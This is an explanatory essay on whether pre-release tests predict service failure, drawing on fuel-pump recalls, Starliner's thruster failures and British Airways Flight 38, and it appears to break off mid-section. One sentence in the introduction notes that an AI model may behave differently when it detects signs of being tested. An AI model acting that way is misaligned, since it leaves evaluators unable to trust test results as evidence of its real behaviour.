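# Do test conditions predict failure in service? Safety-critical hardware and AI systems compared

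## What makes a test representative of service?

A safety-critical part is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as a brake valve or a thruster on a crewed spacecraft. Manufacturers test these parts before anyone depends on them, and customers, regulators and operators rely on the results to trust the parts in service. The tests rarely reproduce service conditions in full. Most are shorter than service, and many run cooler, or apply one stress at a time to a part alone on a bench. A pass is therefore evidence that the part will work in service, and the strength of that evidence depends on which service conditions the test left out.

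AI companies also test their models before release, mostly on tasks that are shorter and tidier than the work people later give them. A good result therefore also needs an argument that the test represents real use before it counts as a prediction. Unlike a valve, a trained model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

### Qualification tests and acceptance tests

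A car's fuel pump is a convenient example. It sits in the tank and pushes petrol to the engine, which stops if the pump does. Its failures are also well documented, because US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to the road-safety regulator. Toyota's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 20V-012* (2020) covers 1,830,752 vehicles with pumps from the Japanese supplier DENSO. Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V455* (2026) covers 850,318 vehicles with a pump from a different supplier.

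A qualification test checks a design. The manufacturer exposes a sample pump to conditions somewhat worse than the worst it expects on the road, to show that pumps of this design will work throughout their intended service. An acceptance test is a milder test of every pump that leaves the factory, meant to catch manufacturing faults such as a bad weld or flawed material. ECSS (2022), the European standard for testing space hardware, makes the same distinction, reserving a dedicated unit for qualification and requiring an acceptance test on each unit that will fly.

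Engineers set the acceptance level above the worst condition they expect in service, and the qualification level above the acceptance level. Acceptance tests have to be milder because the unit goes into service afterwards, and a hard test would use up part of its life. What ECSS calls protoflight testing combines the two on the first flight unit, usually at qualification severity but only for the acceptance duration. Before any of these tests, engineers run development tests to learn how a product behaves, sometimes well outside its intended range.

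Testing terms are less precise outside a particular standard. The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation that works on space programmes, notes that the industry has no universally accepted definition of qualification, so "flight qualified" on a data sheet conveys little without the list of tests behind it. The people who rely on the results are often several steps down the supply chain from those who ran the tests. DENSO's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 20E-026* (2020) names Toyota, Honda, Subaru, Ford, Mazda and Mitsubishi among the buyers of its pumps. A car maker relies on its supplier's tests as well as its own, and a driver relies on both sets of tests without seeing them.

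### Why tests are simpler than service

Tests differ from service partly because of time and cost. Nobody can wait ten years to learn whether a pump lasts that long, and a laboratory that could reproduce every road, climate and grade of petrol would cost more than the cars. Tests also need to give usable results. If a pump stops when exposed to heat, vibration and dirty fuel all at once, the engineer does not know which of them stopped it. Two laboratories also need to get the same result from the same pump, which they will not if one of them tests during a heatwave.

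A test can also be so much harsher than service that it breaks good units. ECSS forbids set-ups that would cause an adequate item to be rejected. To avoid this in vibration tests, engineers sometimes reduce the input at frequencies where the part resonates.

Test designers mostly try to reproduce the effects of an environment on equipment rather than the environment itself. *MIL-STD-810F*, an earlier edition of the US military standard for environmental testing, describes its laboratory methods this way. The approach is sensible, but it works only if the designers know which effects matter. In an example from ECSS, air in a test chamber carries heat from hot parts to cold ones, which evens out temperature differences that would persist in the vacuum of space. Engineers who test in air have to analyse that effect and adjust the severity or duration of the test to compensate.

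### Envelope, mechanism, mode and margin

The service envelope is the full range of conditions a system meets in use, including their combinations and sequences. NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command for ships and their systems, sorts the stresses into natural environments (heat, humidity, sunlight), induced environments (vibration, handling shocks, the part's own waste heat, chemicals) and the duty cycle (how much and how often the equipment runs). For a fuel pump, the envelope includes cold starts, long motorway runs, a car left in the sun with little petrol in the tank, and whatever the petrol contains. It also includes the pump's journey from its factory to the car plant.

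Written specifications tend to be narrower than this. NAVSEA observes that they often leave out the profile of environments over the equipment's life. A US military standard for space vehicles, SMC's *Test Requirements for Launch, Upper-Stage and Space Vehicles* (2014), acknowledges that environments missing from its list, such as lightning, can be severe enough to need separate analysis and testing. The operational profile is how often each condition in the envelope occurs. Two identical cars, one in Minnesota and one in Arizona, have roughly the same envelope but very different profiles.

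A failure mechanism is the physical or logical process that produces a failure, and a failure mode is the form the failure takes for the user. In the DENSO pumps, the mechanism involved the impeller, the small plastic wheel that moves the fuel. Some impellers had a low density and developed surface cracks. They then absorbed petrol, swelled, and rubbed against the pump body until the pump stopped. The failure modes were a warning light, rough running, an engine that would not start, or a stall. Ford's pumps could also cause a stall, but through different mechanisms. Dirt could block the jet pump, a small auxiliary that keeps the main pump supplied. Tight internal clearances also raised friction and made the pump prone to vapour lock, in which petrol turns to vapour and the pump can no longer move it properly.

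The distinction between modes and mechanisms matters because predicting a failure requires knowing its mechanism, whereas what engineers observe in a test is its mode. Toyota's *Amended Defect Information Report* (2020) recounts that when engineers fitted failed pumps to a fleet car, it ran roughly, lost power and stalled at low speed, then returned to normal as soon as they restarted it. A mechanic who saw the car only after the restart would have watched it run well, despite the damaged impeller in the tank. A failure is reversible if it disappears when the conditions that caused it end, so that a later test finds nothing wrong. Several thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule also failed reversibly. They lost thrust in flight when hot and heavily used, and performed normally after cooling.

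Margin is the distance between the severity that a system has been shown to survive and the severity expected in service. To put invented numbers on it, suppose engineers expect the petrol in the tank to reach 60 °C at worst, accept each pump at 65 °C, and qualify the design at 75 °C. Then

margin = severity survived − severity expected = 75 − 60 = 15 degrees.

A test can also include margin by running longer, or for more cycles, than expected in service. If a pump is tested at 75 °C because its tank is expected to reach 60 °C, the 15-degree margin depends on that forecast. If some tanks reach 72 °C, their margin is only 3 degrees, and nobody has noticed. A temperature margin also doesn't show whether the pump can run in a nearly empty tank.

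### Five ways a test can differ from service

A test can differ from service in the level of a stress, in the combination of stresses, in their order and duration, in the configuration of the part, and in what the testers measure. The two recalls supply examples of each. (Neither Toyota's report nor Ford's lists the tests that the pumps passed before sale, so they are evidence about which conditions mattered and not about which test missed them.)

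The obvious requirement is that a test match the level of stress found in service. A pump that runs without fault in petrol at room temperature has not been tested in the heat of the southern United States, where, according to Toyota, the failures were more common.

Combinations of stresses are easier to overlook than single stresses, because a test programme may include each stress separately. If a laboratory runs one pump in a full tank of hot fuel and another in a nearly empty tank of cool fuel, it hasn't tested a pump when fuel is both hot and low. Ford lists low fuel and hot fuel as conditions that each make failure more likely. It gives no figure for the two together, but the combination is a concern because a small amount of petrol warms up faster than a full tank.

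The best evidence on order and duration is Toyota's attempt to reproduce its own pump failures. The engineers suspected a solvent from the manufacturing process. They let it dry on impellers and got cracks, but these did not match the cracks in pumps from customers' cars. They then used low-density impellers, a longer exposure to the drying solvent and repeated changes of temperature to mimic a slow journey to the car plant, and the cracks looked similar. But some of the failed pumps had made the journey quickly, and Toyota traced their cracks to a type of impeller with a weaker surface. Even a test that faithfully copied the slow journey would have missed this second route to failure.

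Configuration means whether the part is alone or installed, and what it is installed in. A dead pump stalls an ordinary car, but most of Toyota's hybrids can still limp some distance, and two Lexus hybrids might shut down completely if the battery charge is low. DENSO's *Amended Defect Information Report (20E-026)* (2020) says that its customers put similar pumps into different fuel systems and engines, and that both the vehicle and its location affect whether the impeller deforms enough to stop the pump. Configuration also includes software. For most of the cars in its recall, Ford kept the original pump and changed the engine-control software so that the pump would not bind, so a bench test of the pump alone could not have distinguished a repaired car from an unrepaired one.

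How well a test represents service also depends on what testers measure and when. DENSO first looked at the overall density of its impellers, which are made of resin, glass fibre and calcium carbonate, but only the resin swells. DENSO (2021) found that the density of the resin alone tracked field failures more closely, and the new measure pointed to further batches of suspect material. Checks made only before and after a thermal test would miss any failure that occurs only while the equipment is hot. ECSS requires functional checks before, during and after thermal tests, and continuous monitoring of equipment that has to operate during launch.

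### Representative of which mechanism?

A test is therefore representative only of particular failure mechanisms, those whose triggering conditions it reproduces. For example, running a fuel pump for ten minutes at room temperature with clean petrol can reveal an existing crack in the casing that opens under working pressure, because the run reproduces that pressure and petrol leaks out. Temperature hardly matters for this fault. But whether petrol will boil inside the pump depends almost entirely on temperature, so even a thousand passes at 20 °C are no evidence that it won't boil in hotter service. The table compares the same short run with the mechanisms in the recalls.

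| Failure mechanism | What sets it off | Ten minutes, room temperature, clean petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Existing crack in the casing leaks | Working pressure | Adequate |
| Petrol turns to vapour in the pump | Hot petrol, made worse by tight clearances | Worthless |
| Impeller swells and rubs | Surface cracks, then long contact with petrol | Worthless for a new pump |
| Dirt blocks the jet pump | Contamination, with little fuel in the tank | Worthless unless the testers add dirt and drain the tank |

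The short run can reveal an existing crack, but it can't show whether one will form later. In Toyota's case, crack formation depended on solvent, time and changes of temperature.

### Three claims a pass may support

People use a passed test to support claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that this unit works now, and passing almost any functional test supports it for the conditions tested. Toyota's fleet car would have passed such a test a minute after stalling.

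A much stronger claim is that the design works throughout its service envelope. This needs an argument that the tests reproduced, with margin, the conditions behind each plausible failure mechanism, and that later units resemble the tested sample. Later units can differ from the sample without anyone noticing. Ford found that its supplier had changed the jet-pump process in June 2021, and that a company further down the supply chain was using the full range of permitted internal clearances, including the tight end. A pump from the middle of that range could legitimately pass qualification, but its result would be little evidence of how pumps at the tight end would perform.

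The remaining claim is that failures will be rarer than a stated rate. Ford projects 8.9 failures per thousand vehicles at ten years or 150,000 miles, which would be roughly 7,600 failures across the whole recall. Any of them could stop an engine in traffic. Yet 991 of every thousand pumps would last the full ten years, so a handful of successful tests could not distinguish this pump from a far better one, even if each test copied service perfectly. The failure rate also depends as much on the operational profile as on the pump. Ford closed its first investigation in July 2023, partly because failures were few. It reopened the investigation in 2025, and that May its reviewers saw that claims rose in summer and in the warmer states, so the same pumps would have a higher failure rate if more of their owners lived in Arizona.

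## Why did Starliner's thrusters fail in flight and then pass?

Boeing built Starliner to carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station for NASA, which wanted two suppliers of such flights, Boeing and SpaceX. Starliner flew without a crew in 2019 and 2022. On 5 June 2024, Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams took off in a Starliner for the Crew Flight Test, the last step before NASA was to approve the design for routine use. NASA had planned a mission of eight to fourteen days, but the capsule returned without them in September, and they came back on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

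Starliner has a crew module, which lands, and a service module behind it, which drops away before re-entry. The thrusters that failed on the way up are on the service module. They are small engines that turn or nudge the spacecraft in short pulses. They sit in enclosed housings called doghouses, close to larger engines that change the orbit.

### The approach to the station

On 6 June, as Starliner approached the station, two of its aft-facing thrusters shut off. With one more failure, the capsule could lose full control of its movement along three axes and its rotation about each of them. Standard flight rules called for an abort at that point, according to R&D World. Then a third and a fourth thruster shut off, and the total reached five.

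NASA later commissioned an investigation, and The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the report at length. With five thrusters out, Starliner had poor control of pitch and yaw and could not move forward towards the station, so it could not dock unless some of the thrusters recovered. The crew flew by hand while controllers on the ground fired the failed thrusters one at a time. Four responded, and Starliner docked. The investigators endorsed the decision to continue. Backing away for a second attempt or returning straight to Earth could have made the thruster problems worse, presumably because either would have required more firing from thrusters that were already hot.

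The guidance system stopped using the five thrusters because the pressure in their combustion chambers went outside a software limit, not because they had broken in the ordinary sense (Emily B, 2026, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*). The limit is there for safety. A thruster starved of one propellant can collect unburnt residue, which may detonate, according to a summary of the investigation on the website New Space Economy. The software worked as intended, and the low pressure was real.

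The investigators found that hand flying did not specifically contribute to the shut-offs (findings reproduced in SpaceQ, 2026), although a pilot may call for more pulses than an autopilot would. They identified the mechanical demand from the guidance system's firing requests as a contributing factor, along with two effects of heat on the oxidiser supply.

### How heat reduced the thrust

Each thruster burns two liquids that ignite on contact, a fuel called monomethylhydrazine and an oxidiser called nitrogen tetroxide. Each liquid enters the combustion chamber through a valve. Inside the valve, a plug called a poppet lifts to let the liquid through and drops to stop it. A Teflon seal keeps the closed valve from leaking.

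During the approach, heat reached the oxidiser valves from several sources. The Sun and the larger engines nearby warmed the housing. The thrusters also heated themselves through heat soakback, in which heat flows from the hot combustion chamber back into the valve after each pulse. A single pulse adds little heat, but when hundreds follow one another, the valve can't cool between them and its temperature climbs.

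The oxidiser is much more sensitive to this than the fuel. *Causes and Mitigation of Fuel Valve Pilot Seal Extrusion* (Waller, Saulsberry and colleagues, 2004) gives boiling points at atmospheric pressure of 21 °C for the oxidiser, nitrogen tetroxide, and 88 °C for the fuel. Pressure in a feed line raises the boiling point, but at about three and a half times atmospheric pressure nitrogen tetroxide still boils at 40 to 45 °C. The liquid can also cavitate, which means it turns to vapour where its pressure drops suddenly, for instance as it rushes through a narrow gap. Either way, the chamber receives a mixture of liquid and bubbles.

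Heat also affected the Teflon seal. Teflon swells as it absorbs the oxidiser, nitrogen tetroxide. When a swollen seal is hot and the poppet strikes it repeatedly, the Teflon creeps out of its seat and into the oxidiser's flow path, a process called extrusion.

A simple relation shows why the two effects add up to a loss of thrust:

oxidiser flow = density × open area × speed.

Bubbles lower the oxidiser's density, and the extruded seal reduces the open area. The liquid speeds up a little, but not enough to compensate, so less oxidiser reaches the chamber. This lowers the chamber pressure and therefore the thrust. The two effects also reinforce each other because, as Emily B notes, an obstruction in the flow can cause cavitation and boiling.

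The relation also explains why the cause was hard to determine. Thrust and chamber pressure depend on the product of the three terms, so a thruster at 80% of its rated thrust might have a badly extruded seal and little vapour, or a sound seal and a lot of vapour. Vapour disappears when the valve cools, but a deformed seal may stay deformed and be worse the next time the valve gets hot.

One thruster, B1A3, never recovered. When controllers fired it again, temperature readings indicated that its valve had opened, but there was no heat from combustion, and chamber pressure stayed below a tenth of normal. New Space Economy reports that the investigators suspected a complete blockage of the oxidiser line and considered debris or a fractured poppet as possible causes, but it considers a severe case of the same extrusion more likely. If so, the extrusion was reversible only when it was less severe.

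### Teflon seals in the Space Shuttle's thrusters

NASA had seen Teflon seals extrude before, in the valves of the Space Shuttle's manoeuvring thrusters, which burned the same two propellants as Starliner's. Waller and colleagues counted 68 cases between 1994 and 2003. Sixteen involved thrusters that had malfunctioned in flight, and technicians found the other 52 during repairs on the ground. In flight, the affected thrusters typically had low or erratic chamber pressure or did not fire on command. The engineers worried that several such failures on one control axis could end a mission or leave the crew unable to control the vehicle.

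An earlier study, *Factors Contributing to Pilot Valve Fuel Seal Extrusion in Orbiter PRCS Thrusters* (Waller, Saulsberry and Albright, 2000), had explained one of the mechanisms. Teflon expands more than ten times as much as the surrounding steel for the same rise in temperature, so a heated Teflon ring in a steel cavity can expand only through the opening. The researchers heated and cooled Teflon samples in a steel fixture that imitated the valve, and measured how far the material came out. The extrusion was permanent and grew with each cycle, though by less each time. Larger temperature swings produced more of it. The study also describes a Shuttle thruster, of a type certified for 20,000 starts, that failed this way in flight only after 399 normal firings.

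The Shuttle's extruded seals don't show that NASA should have foreseen Starliner's failure, because nearly all of them were in the fuel valve, whereas Starliner's were in the oxidiser valve. The Shuttle's oxidiser valve seals tended to fail differently, by absorbing oxidiser, softening and leaking. Waller and colleagues gave several reasons why they extruded less, including that evaporating oxidiser cooled the valve and so reduced the heat soakback that reached the seal. Heat also did not fully explain the extrusion on the Shuttle. Service histories showed no strong link between temperature cycles and extrusion, and many seals stuck out further than heat alone could account for. The researchers attributed part of the damage to oxidiser that leaked across to the fuel side between missions and reacted there.

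The Shuttle work did establish that Teflon close to a hot thruster can creep into the flow path, and that nitrogen tetroxide softens it. Ground firings were also a poor guide to how hot a seal would get in flight. Temperatures after ground firings rarely if ever passed 60 °C, but the Shuttle's flight rules allowed 69 °C in operation, and some thrusters could reach 100 °C during descent. NASA engineers had published these figures twenty years before Starliner carried a crew.

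### The ground and orbital tests of July 2024

While Starliner stayed docked, NASA and Boeing ran two very different thruster tests. In the first, at NASA's White Sands Test Facility in New Mexico, they fired a thruster built for a future Starliner. They fired it under conditions similar to those of the flight up, under harsher "stress-case" conditions, and under those they expected between undocking and the burn that would bring the capsule out of orbit (NASA, 2024).

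Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024) describes how engineers first ran the thruster through one of the most stressful launch-to-docking sequences, with over 1,000 pulses, including an allowance for manual flying. They followed this with five return profiles of 500 pulses. They then added runs with longer and more frequent pulses to get closer to the high temperatures the thrusters had reached in flight, and reproduced the loss of thrust. The Space Review's *Starliner's uncertain future* (August 2024) reports that when the engineers took the thruster apart, they found that the Teflon seal on the oxidiser poppet had swollen and was partly blocking the line.

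A single thruster on a test stand has no other hot thrusters nearby and no sunlit housing around it, so repeating the flight's pulses does not necessarily reproduce the flight's temperatures. The engineers made up the difference with extra runs that worked the thruster harder, but these runs also made the poppet strike the seal more often. Because of this added mechanical load, the amount of extrusion in the test may not match the amount in orbit.

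In the second test, on 27 July, the teams fired 27 of Starliner's own thrusters while it was docked. Tribou (2024), in *Boeing says Starliner hot fire test on ISS went well*, reports that each thruster fired once, for 1.2 seconds if it faced aft and for 0.4 seconds otherwise. They delivered between 97% and 102% of their rated thrust, and one that had earlier dropped to 80% was back at 98%. The exception was the thruster that had failed to recover in June.

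The test showed that the recovered thrusters had no permanent blockage large enough to reduce their thrust when cool. It could show little else, because it left out nearly everything that had gone wrong on 6 June. One short pulse adds very little soakback, and the teams fired the thrusters in sequence, so neighbouring thrusters were not heating one another at the same time.

The condition of the seals also remained uncertain. According to Waller and colleagues, Shuttle valves that failed the repair depot's response test had all worked normally on their previous flights. When engineers looked inside such valves, they found extruded seals that had not yet affected the thruster. A Starliner thruster could therefore produce full thrust when cool even if its seal had already begun to creep.

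The table sets these tests beside the flight and beside the tests that Boeing relied on before it.

| Occasion | How the thrusters fired | Heat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification before flight | Apart from the vehicle, with active cooling between runs | Less than in flight | Extrusion not discovered |
| Approach to the station, June 2024 | Many pulses, with other engines firing nearby | Soakback, neighbouring engines and sunlight | Five thrusters shut off |
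| White Sands, July 2024 | Over 1,000 pulses, five return profiles of 500, then harsher runs | Raised by harder firing | Thrust loss reproduced, seal swollen |
| Docked firing, July 2024 | One pulse of 0.4 or 1.2 seconds per thruster | Little | 97% to 102% of rated thrust |

### Gaps in the qualification tests

NASA chartered its investigation in February 2025 and released the 312-page report a year later, with many technical passages blacked out. The fullest public account of the qualification tests is a summary by New Space Economy, a secondary source that needs some caution. According to that summary, the tests did not cover the conditions of a real mission. Engineers tested the service-module thrusters in isolation, without the heat from the large manoeuvring engines beside them, and actively cooled the thrusters between runs.

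The cooling was meant to shorten the wait before the next run, which saves hours on a test stand. It also removed heat that would otherwise have soaked back into the valve and built up from run to run, and that build-up was one of the conditions that later triggered the failure. A thruster could therefore complete every test firing without its seal getting as hot as it would during an approach to the station with frequent firings.

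The passages of the report that other outlets quote fit this account. SpaceQ lists more representative qualification testing and better sampling of flight data among the investigators' lessons. The Space Review reports that even before the first uncrewed flight in 2019, testing had shown that the thrusters might face temperatures beyond their qualification limits. NASA still accepted the risk for the crewed flight, in the report's words, "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". The thruster failures therefore cannot be attributed entirely to a falsely reassuring test, since people went ahead with the flight despite having evidence that the test did not reach service conditions.

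The White Sands firings suggest that a hotter test could have revealed the extrusion years earlier. NASA and Boeing announced the firings in late June 2024 and had finished them by mid-July, using a single thruster at an existing facility. The Space Review reports that the extrusion surprised Steve Stich, who manages NASA's Commercial Crew Program. By then, however, the engineers had temperatures from the flight to aim for and were looking for a loss of thrust they knew was possible.

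Starliner's two uncrewed flights could have given the same warning, because thrusters failed on both. Three service-module thrusters failed on the 2022 flight, according to Aerospace America. Engineers blamed these early failures on faulty sensors, according to New Space Economy. The flight data made that mistake easy to make, because the flight computers could command pulses as short as five milliseconds, while the spacecraft recorded chamber pressure at much longer intervals. At a hypothetical rate of ten readings a second, it would have caught only about one in twenty five-millisecond pulses. An isolated low reading would have looked much the same whether the thruster was weak or the reading fell between pulses.

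Sparse data explain why the engineers were uncertain, but explain less well why they reached the conclusion they did. Their data were compatible with both a thruster fault and a sensor fault, and only one of these called for a redesign. Jared Isaacman, who was NASA's administrator when the report came out, said that the earlier investigations had often stopped short of the direct cause, and that some diagnoses were wrong because nobody had followed the data far enough. The 2019 and 2022 flights were in effect tests under real service conditions, and the programme did not count the failure they produced as a failure.

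The investigators also found organizational causes. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate during the design phase, so the thrusters operated outside the range they had been qualified for. Under its hands-off contract, NASA knew too little about the hardware to notice or object, and it was more willing to accept risk because it wanted two working suppliers.

### The decision to return without a crew

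By August 2024 Boeing was convinced that its engineers understood the problem and that Wilmore and Williams could come home in Starliner. The Space Review reports that Boeing's public statement cited the White Sands firings, the tests in orbit, and about 100,000 computer simulations of the thrusters. Boeing had first claimed a million simulations but corrected the number half an hour later. The evidence had some force, because the test thruster had gone through five return profiles after a hard ascent, while the thrusters in orbit had only one return to make. Nearly all of the thrusters in orbit had also just shown full thrust.

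NASA objected that nobody could yet connect these results to the flight home. Stich said the agency could not prove that White Sands had reproduced what was happening in orbit, because the thrusters had lost performance at different temperatures and after different numbers of pulses. Boiling and extrusion both contributed, but the engineers did not know in what proportion. So they could not calculate how the thrusters would behave when the return heated them again, or rule out a worse failure at a temperature they had not yet tried.

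Starliner also had leaks in seven of the eight helium manifolds in its service module. Pressurised helium pushes the propellants to the thrusters and operates their valves. NASA was concerned that thruster failures and helium leaks together might leave the spacecraft unable to hold its orientation during the burn to leave orbit, and testing the thrusters alone could not resolve that concern.

Ken Bowersox, a senior NASA official, attributed the disagreement to people with different experience treating the same uncertainty differently. Boeing's engineers trusted their hardware, while others assigned a higher risk to what they did not know. The burden of proof also seems to have been in dispute. In interviews for the later investigation, some participants said they felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Requiring Boeing to show safety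 is easier to defend, because Starliner had just operated outside the conditions of its qualification tests, and those tests no longer supported a presumption that it was safe.

NASA decided in August 2024 to send Starliner back empty, and it landed safely in New Mexico that September. The landing showed that this spacecraft could complete that return with its thrusters in the state they were in. It is much weaker evidence of how risky the return had been, so it doesn't prove that Boeing was right. Even with a one-in-twenty chance of losing the capsule, which nobody would accept for a crew, it would have landed safely nineteen times out of twenty.

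The argument in August had been mostly about the service module, but during the descent a thruster in the crew module, part of a separate propulsion system, also failed to fire. Spaceflight Now reports that this left the craft with no backup, and the investigators concluded that losing the one remaining thruster on that axis would have killed any crew on board. The leading theory was corrosion by an acid that forms when leftover propellant meets carbon dioxide, a mechanism unrelated to hot Teflon.

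The landing could not show why the thrusters had failed either. Starliner discards its service module before re-entry, so engineers could never open the failed valves and inspect the seals. They saw an extruded seal directly only at White Sands. In February 2026, seventeen months after the landing, Aerospace America reported that the root cause of the thruster trouble was still unknown, and NASA's release said that technical work was continuing. This lasting uncertainty supports NASA's doubts in August 2024 more strongly than the safe landing counts against them.

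### The redesign and Starliner-1

*NASA, Boeing Share Update on Commercial Starliner Development Plans* (Dodson, 2026), published on 28 September 2026, gives a fuller account of the thruster problems. After two more years of analysis, NASA and Boeing still attributed them to the two mechanisms from the summer of 2024: high temperatures partly vaporised the oxidiser on its way to the combustion chamber, and the poppet seals extruded. They now had a more specific explanation for the extrusion. A defect of design and manufacture had left the seals without full support, a problem that the excessive heat made worse.

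The first group of changes is meant to reduce overheating. Boeing is adding thermal barriers to keep heat out of the system, and thermal shunts, which carry heat quickly from a hot spot to somewhere that can absorb it. New software will fire the thrusters at a slower pulse rate so that they generate less heat. In ground tests, these changes lowered thruster temperatures by about 100 °F (55 °C). The benefit in orbit depends on how well those tests reproduced heating from the neighbouring engines and the Sun.

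The second change is a new poppet, and it will take longer. CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight* puts the next crewed flight, Starliner-2, in mid-2028, with redesigned valves. Starliner-1 will fly first, carrying cargo but no crew. Dana Weigel, who manages NASA's operations in low Earth orbit, said controllers would deliberately stress the thrusters on that flight to see how the thermal changes perform, and would apply stricter performance limits near the station. Boeing is also adding a faster data recorder, which should make it easier to tell a weak thruster from a bad sensor.

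The Starliner-1 spacecraft is already assembled, but the new poppet still has to be designed, built and tested. A successful flight would therefore be evidence that the thermal changes keep the existing valves cool enough, but it would not test the new poppet. On the current plan, the new poppet would first fly with astronauts aboard, after being tested only on the ground. NASA has said that it will not fly another crew until the propulsion system is fully qualified, so those ground tests will have to include the heat that the first tests missed.

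Starliner-1 had not flown by 27 October 2026. NASA mentioned a December or January launch in September, and Emily B gives January 2027.

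## What does a pass after cooling prove?

If a part passes a test after cooling, it works when cool. Whether the pass supports any stronger claim depends on why the part stopped working, because some causes of failure disappear before the test begins.

### Failures that undo themselves

If heat expands a shaft more than the sleeve it turns in, the gap between them closes and the shaft sticks until both cool. Some valves instead jam as they cool. Liquid that boils in a feed line condenses again, as the oxidiser in Starliner's thrusters presumably did before their docked firing. Ice that blocks a pipe can melt before anyone takes the pipe apart. A cracked solder joint may stop carrying current when heat or vibration pulls the crack open, then carry it again a moment later.

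A failure that comes and goes like this during use is intermittent, and it need not be electrical. *Developing the Use of Neural-Network Test Technology from Avionics to Wiring Systems* describes a loose screw sealed inside an aircraft's control box. When the g-forces varied, the screw floated around and sometimes lodged where it locked the aileron or the elevator. Maintenance staff spent a very long time on false leads before they found it. They would have had little chance of reproducing the fault by moving the controls of a parked aircraft.

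A part that passes after cooling may be undamaged, newly damaged or still defective. A feed line that held vapour for a minute may recover completely, but the same heat would boil the liquid again, even in an identical replacement line. A hot shaft that rubbed against its sleeve may have scored the sleeve, making the shaft stick a little sooner next time. There was the same worry about Starliner's Teflon seals. The cracked solder joint stayed cracked throughout the test, although it showed no symptom.

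### Working out what a retest is worth

Suppose a valve has stuck in service, and engineers think there is a 50% chance that it is defective, meaning that it will stick again when it gets hot. Otherwise the valve is sound and the trouble came from somewhere else. They let it cool, test it, and it passes. Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is defective after all:

P(defective | pass) = P(pass | defective) × P(defective) ÷ P(pass)

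The vertical bar means "given". The rule is easier to follow with 1,000 such valves, 500 defective and 500 sound. Suppose a sound valve passes 99% of the time, and a defective one passes a cold test 95% of the time because the test leaves out the heat that makes it stick. Then 475 defective valves and 495 sound ones pass, so 49% of the valves that pass are defective. The engineers' estimate before the test was 50%, so a pass barely changes it.

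A hot test that defective valves pass only 20% of the time is much more useful. 100 defective valves and 495 sound ones pass, so a valve that passes has a 17% chance of being defective. The next table repeats the calculation for different starting points.

| Chance of a defect before the test | After a cold pass | After a hot pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 49% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 65% |

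The bottom row applies when the engineers already have good evidence that the valve is defective, such as a recording of it sticking. In that case, even if the valve passes a hot test, it is more likely than not to have a defect.

Repeating the cold test helps little. If the results were independent, ten cold passes would lower the chance of a defect from 50% to about 40%. The real reduction is smaller because the results are not independent: the valve is cold every time and passes for the same reason. Failing the cold test is far more informative than passing it. Only 25 defective valves and 5 sound ones would fail, so a valve that fails has an 83% chance of being defective.

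In practice, the 95% and the 20% are hard to know. An engineer can estimate them by running the test on valves with a confirmed defect and counting how many pass. That requires some defective valves and some idea of what makes them stick, but the cause may be what the engineer is trying to find out.

### British Airways Flight 38

On 17 January 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 from Beijing was on its final approach to London Heathrow. At 720 feet, 57 seconds before touchdown, the right engine lost thrust, and the left engine did the same seven seconds later. Both kept running, but neither responded when the autothrottle and then the pilots demanded more power. The aircraft hit the grass about 330 metres short of the paved runway. All 152 people on board survived, one of them with a broken leg, but the aircraft was beyond economic repair.

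In *Report on the accident to Boeing 777-236ER, G-YMMM, at London Heathrow Airport* (Sleight and Carter, 2010), the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that the engines had been short of fuel. The fuel-metering valves had opened fully, which should have let through more than 17,000 kg an hour, but the engines were getting between 2,300 and 2,700. Investigators examined the fuel system and found nothing that could have blocked it. The fuel met its specification and held a normal amount of water. The only physical evidence of the shortage was on the engines' high-pressure pumps, which had fresh marks from cavitation, which occurs when a pump runs short of fuel.

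The investigators concluded that ice had blocked the flow and then melted. Jet fuel always contains some water, and they estimated that the 71 tonnes loaded at Beijing held up to five litres. As fuel cools, dissolved water comes out as tiny droplets, which freeze into crystals and drift with the fuel. Between about −5 °C and −20 °C these crystals stick to surfaces and to one another, most strongly around −12 °C. Colder crystals hardly stick, but ice already on a pipe wall stays there.

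In the first part of the flight, the engines drew fuel from the centre tank. This fuel was above freezing, but its pipes ran through much colder fuel in the main tanks, and ice probably began to form inside the pipes. Later the engines drew on the main tanks, where the fuel started at about −22 °C and cooled to −34 °C. Little new ice would have stuck to the pipes in those tanks. But the pipes in the engine struts had warmer surroundings, and the fuel at their walls may have warmed back into the temperature range in which ice sticks. For more than eight hours, fuel flow averaged only about 3,200 kg an hour. Even the climbs raised it little, because the crew had chosen a gentle climb mode for the passengers' comfort.

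On the approach the engines sped up and slowed down several times, and fuel flow reached about 5,600 kg an hour. The investigators concluded that these surges, perhaps helped by turbulence and warmer air around the struts, released the soft ice all at once. The ice travelled to the fuel-oil heat exchanger, where the engine's oil warms cold fuel as it runs through a bundle of narrow tubes. The exchanger is also meant to protect the parts downstream from ice. It could melt a few flakes as they arrived, but this ice covered the ends of the tubes faster than the oil could melt it.

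In later tests, the investigators could always clear the blockage by reducing the flow to idle, which gave the hot oil time to melt the ice. Another 777 with Rolls-Royce Trent 800 engines showed the same recovery in flight. In late November 2008, its right engine lost power while it was cruising from Shanghai to Atlanta. The engine failed to respond to demands for more thrust for 23 minutes, then recovered when the thrust levers went to idle for a descent. It would probably have run normally in a test after landing, although its high-pressure pump had severe cavitation damage.

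### Reproducing the blockage

The investigators considered flying another 777 through the same conditions but decided against it, partly because ice might not form on any of the flights. They estimated that ice had to block about 95% of some component's cross-section to starve an engine of fuel as badly as on Flight 38. Pressure sensors would not detect a smaller build-up, and cameras could not show it because the cold fuel would be cloudy with ice.

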